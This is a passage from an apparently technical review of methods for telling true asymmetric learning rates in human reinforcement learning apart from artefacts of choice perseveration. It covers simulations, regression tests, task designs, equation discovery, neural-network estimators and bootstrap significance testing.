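In the first history, the agent repeats its choice less than the standard model predicts, which would raise the estimate of α−. In the second, it repeats its choice more than predicted, which would raise the estimate of α+. The net effect depends on which kind of switch is more common, so it may differ between tasks. Fictive updates might therefore create a false asymmetry, but this is only a suspicion, and there isn't a strong reason to expect the asymmetry to favour gains.

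### Noisy updates and actor–critic agents

Softmax randomness is new on every trial, but an error from a noisy update stays in the value and affects later choices. Suppose two options are equally good but a noisy update has left A's value 0.2 too high. With β = 5, the agent picks A 73% of the time, so two successive choices match 61% of the time instead of 50%, ignoring learning in between. Because the outcomes don't explain this extra repetition, a model without noisy updates might fit it with perseveration or, if it has no perseveration term, with a low α−. This too is only a suspicion. The effect would depend on how quickly later outcomes correct the error and on whether larger prediction errors produce more noise.

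An actor–critic agent can imitate an asymmetry. Its critic learns how much reward to expect in the task as a whole. Its actor holds a preference for each option and changes it in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the critic's expectation. Suppose the agent has earned a lot from option A, so the critic's expectation is 0.8. When the agent tries B for the first time, a reward gives an error of 0.2 and a miss gives an error of −0.8. A standard model that starts B at 0.5 would calculate errors of 0.5 and −0.5 and need α− to be four times α+ to reproduce the change in preference. If the critic's expectation were only 0.2, the false asymmetry would favour gains.

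Simulations support part of this argument. Researchers fitted several standard models to actor–critic agents in a task with reward probabilities of 70% and 30%, which swapped every 100 trials. The models with a choice trace predicted the choices best, and separate learning rates weren't necessary. The hybrid model may therefore capture much of the actor–critic agent's behaviour through φ, and a model without φ is at greater risk of a false asymmetry. But these comparisons measured how well the models predicted choices, so they don't show whether the estimates of α+ and α− were equal.

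### What a recovery test covers

A recovery test covers only the alternatives that someone has simulated. The hybrid model succeeded with Sugawara and Katahira's agents, but this is no evidence that it would correctly identify a symmetric agent that forgets or one whose learning rate falls. Vidal-Perez and colleagues' symmetric agents also learned at a constant rate and differed from a standard learner only in their perseveration.

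Testing each feature separately may not be enough, because their effects can add up or cancel out. When outcomes are gains, perseveration and forgetting towards zero both tend to raise the estimate of α+ and lower that of α−, while an unexpectedly high starting value does the opposite. Adding a parameter for every feature to the fitted model is risky with only a few hundred choices, because several of these parameters explain the same repetition.

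A more practical approach is to repeat the simulations of Vidal-Perez and colleagues with every symmetric learner plausible for the task, and to run the planned analysis on the simulated choices. If the participants' asymmetry is clearly larger than any of the simulated ones, the researcher can reject the simulated learners as the explanation, but not learners left out of the simulations.

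## Tasks and behavioural patterns meant to separate a true asymmetry from a false one

Because model fits can mistake repetition for asymmetric learning, researchers have looked for behavioural signatures, which are patterns in the raw choices that only an asymmetric learner would produce. A signature is visible in a plot of the choices, and finding it doesn't require a prior or a search algorithm. To check that only asymmetric learners produce the pattern, a researcher simulates agents with and without the asymmetry on the same task. The symmetric agents should include some that perseverate.

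### Three patterns from simple tasks

In *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, Palminteri and Lebreton linked three patterns to confirmation bias. Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested them in blocks of 24 trials, with 50,000 simulations per setting. One group of agents did not perseverate and had asymmetries (α+ − α−) from −0.6 to 0.6 around an average learning rate of 0.4, with β = 2.21. The other group consisted of the symmetric agents modelled on Palminteri and colleagues' full-feedback participants, with φ from −3 to 3.

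**A growing preference between equal options.** Both options give a reward half the time, so neither is better, but an agent with a confirmation bias still comes to prefer one. An early reward raises that option's value, and later unrewarded choices barely lower it. Agents with symmetric learning rates also develop a preference if they perseverate, meaning they tend to repeat past choices. With the perseveration parameter φ at the participants' average of 2.43, an agent that values both options equally repeats its first choice 72% of the time. After choosing the same option three times in a row, it chooses that option again 86% of the time. Even an agent that chooses at random picks its more frequent option on an average of 58% of 24 trials, so researchers have to compare the preference with a simulated baseline rather than with 50%.

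**Slow reversal.** One option is rewarded on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and the probabilities swap after trial 12. An agent with a confirmation bias is slow to switch because it learns little from the misses that follow the swap. Perseveration also slows switching. Suppose a symmetric agent with φ = 2.43 has chosen A throughout the first half and values A at 0.6 and the untried option at 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. After three misses in a row, it still chooses A about 73% of the time.

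A preference for risk separates confirmation bias from perseveration. In this task, a safe option always gives 0, while a risky one gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent with a large confirmation bias overvalues the risky option and prefers it. Perseveration pushes symmetric agents towards the safe option, so it can't produce a preference for the risky one.

Unfortunately, it only appears when the asymmetry is large. With partial feedback, even a symmetric agent that doesn't perseverate avoids the risky option. After a few losses it turns to the safe option and no longer sees the outcomes that would correct its low estimate. If the risky option's value is Q and the safe option's is 0, the agent takes 1 + e^(−βQ) trials on average to choose the risky option once. In the long run, the share of risky choices is therefore

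$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{E}\left[e^{-\beta Q}\right]}$$

where E is the average over the values that Q takes after successive risky choices. For a symmetric agent, Q is zero on average, but low values raise the exponential more than high values lower it, so the share is below one half. With β = 2.21 and an average learning rate of 0.4, the share is 36% for a symmetric agent, 42% for an asymmetry of 0.1 and 50% for an asymmetry of 0.2. Vidal-Perez and colleagues likewise found a preference for the risky option only at asymmetries above the human average of about 0.1. Most people with a real bias would therefore fail this test, especially if they also perseverate. Passing it isn't conclusive either, because some people may simply like risk.

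### Katahira's regression test

Katahira (2018) turned the way old outcomes fade under unequal learning rates into a test. It uses only cases in which the participant chose the same option on trials t − 1 and t, and predicts whether they choose it again:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{stay})}{P(\text{switch})} = b_0 + b_1 R_t + b_2 R_{t-1} + b_3 R_t R_{t-1}$$

R is 1 for a reward and 0 for a miss. The interaction, b₃, measures how much the latest reward changes the influence of the one before it. If the option's value was Q before these two outcomes, the update rule gives

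$$b_3 = -\beta\,(\alpha^+ - \alpha^-)\,\left[\alpha^+(1-Q) + \alpha^- Q\right]$$

The bracket is positive, so b₃ is negative when α+ is larger than α−, positive when α− is larger, and zero when they are equal. With β = 5, Q = 0.5, α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0.1, b₃ is −0.375. Perseveration shouldn't affect b₃, because choosing the same option twice changes the choice trace by the same amount whatever the outcomes, and this change affects only b₀.

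This derivation holds for a single starting point, but a real regression pools trials on which the agent's values and choice traces differ. Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested it on simulated groups of 20 agents. They began with Katahira's task, a 200-trial block in which the two options' reward probabilities, 70% and 30%, swapped three times. As Katahira had found, agents with positive φ did not show a false bias in this task, but those with negative φ had a negative b₃, like agents with a confirmation bias. In a 50-trial task with fixed reward probabilities of 25% and 75%, symmetric agents had a negative b₃ at every level of φ.

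The fixed payoffs probably explain much of this second failure. Suppose that when an agent has chosen the same option twice, it was the better option in 80% of cases. That share is 97% among cases with two rewards, 80% with one and 31% with none. A reward on trial t therefore raises the chance that the agent is on the better option by 49 percentage points if the previous trial was a miss, but by only 17 if it was rewarded. Since agents tend to stay with the better option anyway, the latest reward appears to matter more after a miss, which makes b₃ negative without any asymmetry. Reversals weaken this effect because the option that currently pays more is not always the one the agent has learned to prefer. The effect can't explain every false result, because agents with negative φ still had a negative b₃ in simulations where both options paid half the time.

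Sugawara and Katahira applied the test to their 143 participants because, unlike a model fit, it doesn't assume a particular formula for how past outcomes affect choices. They found no evidence of asymmetric learning, in agreement with their hybrid model. This null result is somewhat more trustworthy than a positive one would have been, since most of the test's known errors make b₃ too negative. But strong perseveration can raise b₃ slightly in reversal tasks, which could have hidden a small bias.

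### The entropy of staying and switching

Other researchers summarise choices by how predictable they are. Woo, Balaji and Soltani (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty*, used conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one quantity remains once another is known. For an agent that stays with probability p after a reward, the entropy after rewards is

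$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of an agent's choice to stay or switch after a reward is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the agent always does the same thing. Woo and colleagues weight this entropy by how often rewards occur, and weight the entropy after misses by how often misses occur. They also calculate measures that account for whether the agent's last choice was the better option.

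One study simulated agents with known learning rates α+ and α− in 80-trial blocks, with payoffs of 80% and 20% that swapped halfway. It then trained a linear classifier on the entropy measures to predict which learning rate was larger, tested the classifier on unseen agents, and concluded that the measures can reveal a positivity bias. The test was easier than an analysis of real data because the study averaged each block's measures over ten repeated simulations.

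A more serious limitation is that none of these agents perseverated. After a first choice, the symmetric agent with φ = 1.5 from the earlier example and the asymmetric agent that imitates it have the same entropies, 0.81 bits after a reward and 1.00 after a miss. Longer histories might separate them, but showing this would require adding perseverating agents to the test.

### Four options in two phases

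Full feedback would remove the sampling problem in the risk task, because the agent would see the risky option's outcomes even while choosing the safe one. But it would also remove the average preference that would indicate an asymmetry. An agent with a confirmation bias overvalues the risky option while choosing it and undervalues it while choosing the safe one, so some agents would settle on the risky option and others on the safe one, with no preference on average.

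Vidal-Perez and colleagues' proposed design avoids this by making it clear which options the agent should choose. Each of four options pays an amount drawn from a normal distribution:

| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Partner during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High mean, high variance | 2 | 1 | Low mean, low variance |
| High mean, low variance | 2 | 0.5 | Low mean, high variance |
| Low mean, high variance | 1 | 1 | High mean, low variance |
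| Low mean, low variance | 1 | 0.5 | High mean, high variance |

In the learning phase, the agent sees each pair 50 times with full feedback and mostly chooses the high-mean options. In the test phase, it chooses 50 times between the two high-mean options and 50 times between the two low-mean options. It gets no feedback, so its values no longer change.

The prediction follows from where the values come to rest. For an option the agent always chooses, α+ applies to outcomes above its value and α− to those below. The value stops drifting when the two pulls balance:

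$$\alpha^+\,\mathrm{E}[\max(X-Q,0)] = \alpha^-\,\mathrm{E}[\max(Q-X,0)]$$

If the outcome X is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the solution is Q = μ + kσ, where k depends only on the ratio of the two learning rates and is positive when α+ is larger. For an option the agent never chooses, the rates swap roles and the solution is Q = μ − kσ. A confirmation bias therefore raises the value of the high-mean option and lowers the value of the low-mean option, and each effect is larger when that option's variance is higher.

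| Option | Resting value, rates 0.6 and 0.2 | Resting value, rates 0.45 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| High mean, high variance | 2.44 | 2.10 |
| High mean, low variance | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Low mean, high variance | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Low mean, low variance | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The agent should therefore prefer high variance in the high-mean pair and low variance in the low-mean pair. One figure caption in the first version of the preprint gives high variance as the preferred option in both pairs. This contradicts the derivation and the main text, and is presumably a mistake.

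In simulations, symmetric agents had no preference in either test pair, whether or not they perseverated. This is partly because each learning pair contains one high-variance and one low-variance option. The better option is therefore equally easy to identify in both pairs, and agents choose the two high-mean options about equally often, so their choice traces don't favour either one on average.

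The test's weakness is that a typical human asymmetry has only a small effect. With β = 2.21, learning rates of 0.6 and 0.2 give a preference of about 62%, but the more typical rates of 0.45 and 0.35 give only about 53%. Chance differences between agents are much larger. At a learning rate of 0.4, the difference in learned value between two equally good options varies with recent outcomes, with a standard deviation of about 0.56, whereas the bias shifts it by 0.05. More test choices wouldn't help much, since the values stay fixed during the test. A study with one learning phase per person would probably need several hundred participants to detect a typical bias. Having each person repeat the experiment with new symbols would be cheaper than recruiting that many.

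The design needs a trial with people. Vidal-Perez and colleagues only simulated it, and their revised version still presents it as a proposal.

### What else could produce the four-option pattern

Besides perseveration, another alternative to rule out is that a learner doesn't value outcomes in proportion to their size. Its utility curve, which gives the subjective worth of each outcome, could bend at a reference point such as 1.5, the average payoff in this task. The table shows what several kinds of learner would prefer in the test phase. All of them learn symmetrically except those with a named bias.

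| Learner | High-mean pair | Low-mean pair |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | High variance | Low variance |
| Reverse of confirmation bias | Low variance | High variance |
| α+ above α− for chosen and unchosen options alike | High variance | High variance |
| General liking for risk | High variance | High variance |
| Losses relative to 1.5 count more than gains | Low variance | Low variance |
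| Sensitivity falls with distance from 1.5 | Low variance | High variance |
| Sensitivity rises with distance from 1.5 | High variance | Low variance |
| Symmetric, with or without perseveration | None | None |

The design can therefore separate confirmation bias from a general liking for risk and from ordinary loss aversion. It can't separate a liking for risk from a bias towards good news that applies equally to chosen and unchosen options, because each favours the high-variance option in both pairs.

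The most serious rival explanation is a learner whose sensitivity rises with distance from the reference point, which could happen if people give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes of the whole session. Most of the best outcomes come from the high-mean, high-variance option, and most of the worst come from the low-mean, high-variance option. Such a learner would therefore show the predicted pattern even with equal learning rates and no confirmation bias. A significant result would be good evidence against plain perseveration, but it wouldn't uniquely identify unequal learning rates, contrary to what Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest.

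An extension could separate these explanations by adding two more options with a mean of 2, one with high variance and one with low, and pairing each with an option with a mean of 3. The agent would mostly choose the better option in each pair, not the new ones with a mean of 2. A confirmation bias predicts that the agent would then prefer the low-variance one of the two new options, although it prefers the high-variance one of the original options with a mean of 2. A utility curve with one reference point for the whole session predicts the same preference in both cases. The test would be less clear if people used a separate reference point for each pair.

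### Forced choices

On a forced-choice trial, the experiment determines which option's outcome the participant learns about. For example, on some trials in three experiments by Chambon and colleagues (2020), participants watched someone else choose. Studies of language models also compare free and forced choices.

Forced trials can separate learning from repetition because a choice the participant didn't make may not create a habit. In Vidal-Perez and colleagues' model, an observed choice changes the option's value, but both choice traces decay. The table shows how often three agents with β = 5 and starting values of 0.5 would choose an option after seeing one outcome from it.

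| Agent | Free choice: after reward, after miss | Forced choice: after reward, after miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of 0.2, φ = 1.5, τ = 0.4 | 75%, 52% | 62%, 38% |
| Rates of 0.44 and 0 on all trials | 75%, 50% | 75%, 50% |
| Rates of 0.44 and 0 after free choices, 0.2 after forced ones | 75%, 50% | 62%, 38% |

Forced trials clearly distinguish the perseverating agent from one that always learns more from good outcomes, but not from one whose bias applies only to its own choices. That is a problem because confirmation bias may well work this way. The best model in Chambon and colleagues' study had a single learning rate for observed choices, whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. Both a confirmation bias limited to one's own choices and symmetric learning with perseveration would produce this result.

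Forced trials can still improve the estimates by breaking up runs of the same choice. If an agent with φ = 1.5 and τ = 0.4 has chosen A three times, its choice trace adds about 1.2 to the log-odds of choosing A again. After two forced trials this falls to 0.4, and if both trials showed B, the agent's estimate of A doesn't change. The same learned values then occur with different amounts of habit, which is necessary for separating their effects in a fit. Forced trials also provide outcomes from options the agent would otherwise avoid.

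Sugawara and Katahira also fitted the hybrid model to the 16 participants in an experiment by Niv and colleagues (2012), which included forced choices and options with different levels of risk. φ was close to zero and α− was larger than α+, as in the original analysis. They suggested that the forced choices might have weakened the effect of past choices. This is plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the forced trials alone.

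Vidal-Perez and colleagues found a false asymmetry with MAP estimation even in Chambon and colleagues' three designs with forced trials. The fitted model gave forced trials their own learning rate, so the outcomes of those trials provided no direct information about α+ and α−. Using the same two rates for free and forced trials would make the forced outcomes more informative, but only if people learn from both in the same way. Where that is doubtful, a researcher can instead compare the fitted asymmetry with estimates from simulated symmetric agents, as Vidal-Perez and colleagues do in their bootstrap test.

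## Recovering the prediction errors and the update rule themselves

Besides checking the parameters, a researcher can compare the prediction errors in a known agent's log with those a fitted model infers. This matters for brain-imaging studies like that of Lefebvre and colleagues, which rely on the inferred errors. A model with the wrong learning rates can still pass this test.

### Why a wrong learning rate gives nearly the right errors

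Suppose an agent keeps receiving outcomes from one option with a fixed payoff probability. The agent learns at rate α, and the researcher assumes a rate of α′. Over many trials, the correlation between the true and inferred errors is

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + \alpha'}{\alpha + \alpha' - \alpha\alpha'} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{(2-\alpha)(2-\alpha')}}{2}$$

If the true learning rate is 0.2 and the assumed rate is 0.7, the true and recovered prediction errors still have a correlation of 0.91. In the worst case, where one rate is close to 0 and the other is 1, the correlation is 0.71. It stays high because each error is the current outcome minus a value estimate, and the current outcome is the same in both series. At a learning rate of 0.2, that outcome accounts for 90% of the variance of the error.

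Researchers checked this with brain scans from the 16 participants in the risk experiment by Niv and colleagues. They calculated prediction errors for an option that paid either 0 or 40 cents, using every learning rate from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The estimated signal in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, hardly depended on the rate. For most participants, the best and worst rates differed by less than two points of log-likelihood. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know where the brain responds to surprising rewards, but it also means that such data can barely distinguish a prediction error from the reward itself, since an error computed with α = 0 is the reward minus a constant.

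Drifting payoffs make the errors more sensitive to the learning rate. The same researchers analysed a four-option task with slowly drifting payoffs. For one option with that amount of drift, the worst-case correlation is only about 0.2. The errors of an agent that never learns contain the whole drift, while those of an agent with α = 1 contain only the latest change.

### A ten-trial example

The agent in this example has a strong positivity bias, with α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0.1. It starts at a value of 0.5 and chooses the same option ten times. The symmetric model uses a single rate of 0.25, the average of α+ and α−.

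| Trial | Outcome | True error | Error from the symmetric model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.64 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.78 | −0.48 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.52 |

The two series have a correlation of 0.98, although the model has no asymmetry. A fit might return a different single rate, but the correlation would change little. It is 0.88 for a rate of 1, 0.96 for a rate of 0.5, and 0.99 for a rate of 0, so a model that never learns does slightly better than one that learns.

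The asymmetry mainly shifts the agent's value upwards, and constant shifts don't affect a correlation. In a long session with equally frequent rewards and misses, the true errors would average 0.2 after rewards and −0.8 after misses. The symmetric model's errors would average 0.5 and −0.5, but their correlation with the true errors would still be 0.99. Even calculated separately for rewards and misses, each correlation would be about 0.97. A high correlation between true and inferred errors is therefore weak evidence that the fit has the right asymmetry.

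The balance between positive and negative errors is more informative. Each change in an option's value is a learning rate times an error, so over any run of trials

$$\alpha^+ S^+ - \alpha^- S^- = Q_{\text{end}} - Q_{\text{start}}$$

where S⁺ is the sum of the positive errors and S⁻ is the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. The right-hand side stays small while the sums keep growing, so S⁻/S⁺ approaches α+/α−. In the ten trials above, the true ratio is 2.5 and is still rising towards 4. The symmetric model gives 1.2 and would approach 1 for any agent, because its two rates are equal. When testing a fitting method, a researcher should therefore compare this ratio in the log and in the fit, as well as the correlation. Rescaling all the rewards doesn't affect it.

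### Finding the update rule by regression

A researcher can infer the update rule from the data instead of choosing it in advance. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) does this by regression. The researcher supplies a list of candidate terms, such as the outcome r, the value Q, their product rQ and the square Q². The algorithm finds the weights that best predict how Q changes from trial to trial, deletes the terms with weights below a threshold, and refits the rest. It repeats the deletion and refitting until no more terms drop out.

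With outcomes of 1 and 0, the rule with two learning rates becomes

$$\Delta Q = \alpha^+ r - \alpha^- Q - (\alpha^+ - \alpha^-)\,rQ$$

For learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the three weights are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. The last weight, on the rQ term, is zero when the rates are equal, so SINDy finds the asymmetry only if it keeps that term.

In *Data Driven Equation Discovery Reveals Non-linear Reinforcement Learning in Humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues tested SINDy on simulated agents whose learning rules were known. The probability of reward drifted between 10% and 90%. On each of 100 trials, an agent saw a reward or no reward and reported its estimate of that probability. They ran 100 simulations for each of three learning rules. Each simulation had 100 agents with identical parameters, so SINDy received 10,000 noiseless reports at a time.

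| True rule | Correct form found | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| One constant learning rate | 64% | Only the outcome (24%) or only the previous value (12%) |
| A learning rate that decays over time | 99% | Unnecessary extra terms |
| Separate α+ and α− | 35% | One constant learning rate (50%), only the outcome (11%) or only the previous value (4%) |

SINDy thus missed the asymmetry in about two thirds of the simulations that had one. LaFollette and colleagues consider the simpler equations appropriate in these cases, since an agent with rates of 0.40 and 0.41 behaves almost exactly like one with a single rate. That is reasonable for rates so close together, but few of the simulated pairs were that close. Two rates drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by more than 0.41 in 35% of cases, so if only the size of the difference mattered, SINDy would have missed every asymmetry below about 0.41.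 This is rough, because rates near 0 or 1 also led to simpler equations, but SINDy would probably miss an asymmetry of 0.1, the typical human estimate.

The threshold is the likely cause. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) warns that too high a threshold removes important terms, and that short or infrequently sampled recordings can lead to the wrong equation. A wrong equation can still fit well, as the equations discovered for the asymmetric agents show. They reproduced the reported values with a median R² of 0.98, even though most of the equations had no asymmetry.

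The success with decaying learning rates also depended on the list of candidate terms, which included three exponential decays. SINDy can't find a term that isn't on the list. When LaFollette and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the reported values, recovery improved with more trials and levelled off at about 50 trials per agent. But the asymmetric agents in that test had learning rates of 0.8 and 0.2, which made the asymmetry unusually easy to find.

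None of these agents made choices, so the test did not include perseveration. To use SINDy on a bandit task, a researcher would first have to infer the values with a fitted model, and any false asymmetry in that model could carry over into the equation.

SINDy can nevertheless find rules that researchers would not have thought to fit. Applied to estimates reported by people, it produced

$$\Delta Q = a\,r - b\,Q^2$$

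To see what a model with two learning rates would make of such a learner, we can divide each change by its prediction error. The result is a pair of equivalent learning rates that depend on the current value, with

$$\alpha^+ - \alpha^- = \frac{a - bQ}{1 - Q}$$

Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. At a value of 0.25, the equivalent learning rates are 0.23 for a reward and 0.10 for a miss. At a value of 0.6, they are 0.14 and 0.24. A standard fit could therefore show a positivity bias when rewards are rare and a negativity bias when they are common, even though the learner uses the same rule in both cases.

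### Using a network to detect a missing mechanism

A recurrent neural network carries information from one trial to the next and can learn many ways in which choices depend on past choices and rewards. If the network predicts new choices much better than the researcher's model does, the model is probably missing something. If the two predict equally well, the model's remaining errors may just be noise.

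Researchers tested this idea on 300 artificial agents whose decision rules were known. The agents performed a two-step task, in which a first choice leads, with some randomness, to a second choice that may earn a reward. One hundred agents combined simple reward learning with planning, 100 repeated earlier choices out of habit, and 100 chose at random, but with a preference between the options that changed from trial to trial. Each agent completed three blocks of 200 trials. The researchers used one block to train the network, the next to decide when to stop training, and the last to test its predictions.

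The researchers then considered a laboratory that knew only one of the three models and had to decide whether each agent followed it. Comparing that model's predictions with the network's gave the right answer in about 86% of cases, versus 70% when logistic regression replaced the network. The network had an advantage because its initial training used 200 other agents of the same three kinds.

The habitual agents perseverated but ignored rewards, so the test didn't include symmetric learners that perseverate, which would be harder to detect. For example, after three rewards, the earlier symmetric agent with φ = 1.5 repeats its choice 92% of the time, and the asymmetric model that imitates it predicts 89%. This error lowers the model's log-likelihood by an average of only 0.005 points per choice, or one point over 200 such choices. A network's own estimation errors could easily lower its log-likelihood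 by more than that, and the researcher would then conclude that the asymmetric model was adequate.

Even when the network does predict better, the comparison doesn't identify the missing mechanism. The researcher still has to propose one and test it.

### Networks that estimate the parameters directly

Rmus, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation*, trained recurrent networks to estimate an agent's parameters from its sequence of choices and outcomes. They trained the networks on many simulated agents whose parameters were known. The method doesn't calculate a likelihood, so it also works for models whose likelihood is too complicated to compute.

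In one test, the agents had α+, α−, β and a tendency to repeat their most recent choice. They performed a reversal task with a few hundred trials. The table gives rank correlations between true and estimated parameters for agents that weren't used to train the network.

| Parameter | MAP | Network |
|---|---|---|
| α+ | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| α− | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| β | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Tendency to repeat | 0.78 | 0.79 |

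The network did about as well as MAP and had the same difficulty with α+. The two methods' estimates were also highly correlated with each other, so Rmus and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to the model and the amount of data rather than to either method. A plausible reason is that an agent just rewarded is usually choosing the better option already, so a higher α+ makes little difference to its next choice.

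Poor recovery of one rate can create a false asymmetry even without perseveration. A network trained to minimise squared error pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of its training examples. If the correlation between true and estimated values is ρ, the average estimate is roughly

$$\text{training average} + \rho^2\,(\text{true value} - \text{training average})$$

Suppose the learning rates in training averaged 0.5, and the network is then applied to symmetric agents with a rate of 0.2. Given the correlations above, it would on average estimate α+ at about 0.42 and α− at about 0.26. These agents would appear to have a positivity bias of 0.16, which is larger than the typical human estimate. Agents with a rate of 0.8 would appear to have a negativity bias of the same size. These figures are approximate, and Rmus and colleagues did not measure this effect, but anyone who uses such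 a network to study asymmetry should test it on symmetric agents with several different learning rates.

Rmus and colleagues also trained networks to identify which model had generated the choices. The networks confused the models less often than the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which, like BIC, penalises extra parameters. But the candidate reward learners for the reversal task had either both unequal learning rates and perseveration or neither, so the results don't show whether a network could distinguish one from the other.

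A network does not protect against a missing mechanism either. Rmus and colleagues trained one to estimate the parameters of a reward-learning model, then gave it choices from Bayesian agents. The effects of the Bayesian parameters appeared in its estimates of the learning rate and β, much as they did with MAP. Rmus and colleagues did not report a separate result for symmetric agents that repeat their choices, and their repetition parameter covered only the latest choice, as in Palminteri and colleagues' model.

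Choosing the training examples requires as much care as choosing a prior. Networks trained on a narrow range of parameters made large errors outside it, and networks trained only on long sessions did badly on short ones. Training on a mixture of session lengths gave more reliable results.

### Update rules written by networks and language models

A network can also replace only the update rule and leave the rest of the learning model in place. In *Predictive and Interpretable*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023) trained a small network this way on the choices of 825 people, who each made 150 choices between four options with drifting payoffs. The network received the value of the chosen option and the reward, and returned the change in value. Eckstein and colleagues could then plot the learned rule and compare it with the standard one.

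The rules were similar for options with high values, but options with low values stayed low whatever the reward. Eckstein and colleagues caution that a single network trained on different kinds of people may learn a rule that none of them uses. Inattentive participants would have low values and respond weakly to rewards, while attentive participants would have high values and respond strongly.

A flexible update rule could make perseveration easier to recognise. After a first miss, the symmetric agent with φ = 1.5 behaves as though the option's value had risen slightly. A network can learn this rise, which an ordinary learning rate can't produce. A learned rule that raises an option's value after a miss is a reason to suspect perseveration.

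Eckstein and colleagues also added a network that received past choices but not rewards, and concluded that people's choices depend partly on a process that ignores rewards. This process resembles the choice trace in the hybrid model. But the value network could still account for some repeated choices by adding a constant to an option's value whenever the agent chooses it. After a first choice, moving this constant from one network to the other leaves the predictions unchanged. The more flexible fitted networks reproduced human behaviour well in simulation, but this doesn't show that the method would recover a known rule.

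Language models can write complete learning models as short programs. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, which gives a language model a task description and some of the best programs so far, and asks for new ones. DisCo fits each program to the first half of a participant's trials and calculates its BIC on the second half. Automatic checks reject programs that use information the participant didn't yet have, such as later outcomes. DisCo also tries to remove parameters that are highly correlated with others or hardly vary between people. Each run produces 200 candidate programs.

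One of the data sets came from 386 people who each made 90 choices among three options, with the best option changing every 15 trials. The standard model, with separate learning rates α+ and α−, had a BIC of 76.1 on participants held back for testing. Searches that started from this model reached 74.5 on average, and searches that started without any learning rule reached 70.6. The best program had a single learning rate and let the values of unchosen options decay. Here, people differ in how quickly they forget rather than in how they respond to good and bad outcomes.

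This fits with the earlier calculation that forgetting can imitate a learning asymmetry, but it isn't strong evidence that these participants learned symmetrically. DisCo's preference for fewer parameters could remove a small but real difference between α+ and α−. Forgetting could also substitute for perseveration, which the standard model didn't include. Kwon and colleagues use the new program to predict that, after a reversal, people should take longer to choose the newly better option if they have ignored it for longer. A choice trace predicts the same delay, because an option's trace keeps falling while the participant chooses something else.

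Kwon and colleagues evaluated DisCo on human data, for which the true rule is unknown. Running it on symmetric agents that perseverate would show how often it writes a program with one learning rate and a choice trace, and how often it uses forgetting or unequal learning rates instead. This test would take little compute, since a run takes one to two hours on a workstation with two graphics cards.

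## What the tests imply for studies of human learners

A known agent can serve as a control in a study of people. Suppose the average fitted asymmetry is 0.03 for symmetric agents that do the same task and perseverate as strongly as the participants. A researcher should then expect about 0.03 from participants who have no learning asymmetry. The researcher can claim a positivity or confirmation bias only if the participants' estimate is clearly higher.

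### The bootstrap test

Vidal-Perez and colleagues turned this comparison into a significance test. For each experiment, they took these steps:

1. They fitted every participant's choices by maximum likelihood with a model that has one learning rate and a choice trace. This estimates how strongly each participant perseverates, on the assumption that they learn symmetrically.
2. They simulated 1,001 data sets from each participant's fitted values, using the task that the participant had done.
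3. They fitted the hybrid model to every simulated data set and recorded α+ − α−. An experiment with 50 participants gives 50,050 of these false asymmetries.
4. From this pool they drew as many values at random as the experiment had participants, and averaged them. They did this 10,000 times, which gave 10,000 group averages that symmetric learners could have produced.
5. They fitted the hybrid model to the participants' real choices and calculated the share of the 10,000 simulated averages that were at least as large as the human average. This share is the p-value.

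For example, if 120 of the simulated averages reach the human average, p is 0.012. The test is one-sided, so a researcher looking for a negativity bias would count the simulated averages at or below the human average instead.

Because each draw comes from the whole pool, the mix of strong and weak repeaters varies between simulated groups. The test therefore treats the participants as a sample from a wider population, as an ordinary t-test does.

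The fits have to use maximum likelihood. When Vidal-Perez and colleagues ran the test on choices from simulated symmetric learners, it correctly showed no significant asymmetry, but a version using MAP estimation failed this check. With MAP, the prior pulls φ towards zero in step 1, so the agents in step 2 repeat their choices too rarely. Their false asymmetries are then too small, which makes learners that are truly symmetric look unusually asymmetric by comparison.

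### Why zero is the wrong benchmark

A t-test on the fitted asymmetries compares their average with zero. In experiments of normal length, this is usually the wrong comparison, because the fitted asymmetries of symmetric learners don't average zero.

Suppose a group of human learners has an average fitted asymmetry of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.02. That is 2.5 standard errors above zero, which most researchers would report as a bias. But if the averages for groups of symmetric agents on the same task have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the human result is only one standard deviation above that mean, and p is about 0.16.

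The right benchmark depends on the task, the number of trials, the estimator and how much the participants perseverate, so a researcher can't take it from someone else's paper. It can also be below zero.

### The bias under the hybrid model

Sugawara and Katahira tested 143 people online, each with both partial and full feedback. Without a perseveration term, their fits showed clear positivity bias with partial feedback (t = 4.70) and confirmation bias with full feedback. In the hybrid model with a gradual choice trace, neither bias was significant (p = 0.59 and p = 0.36).

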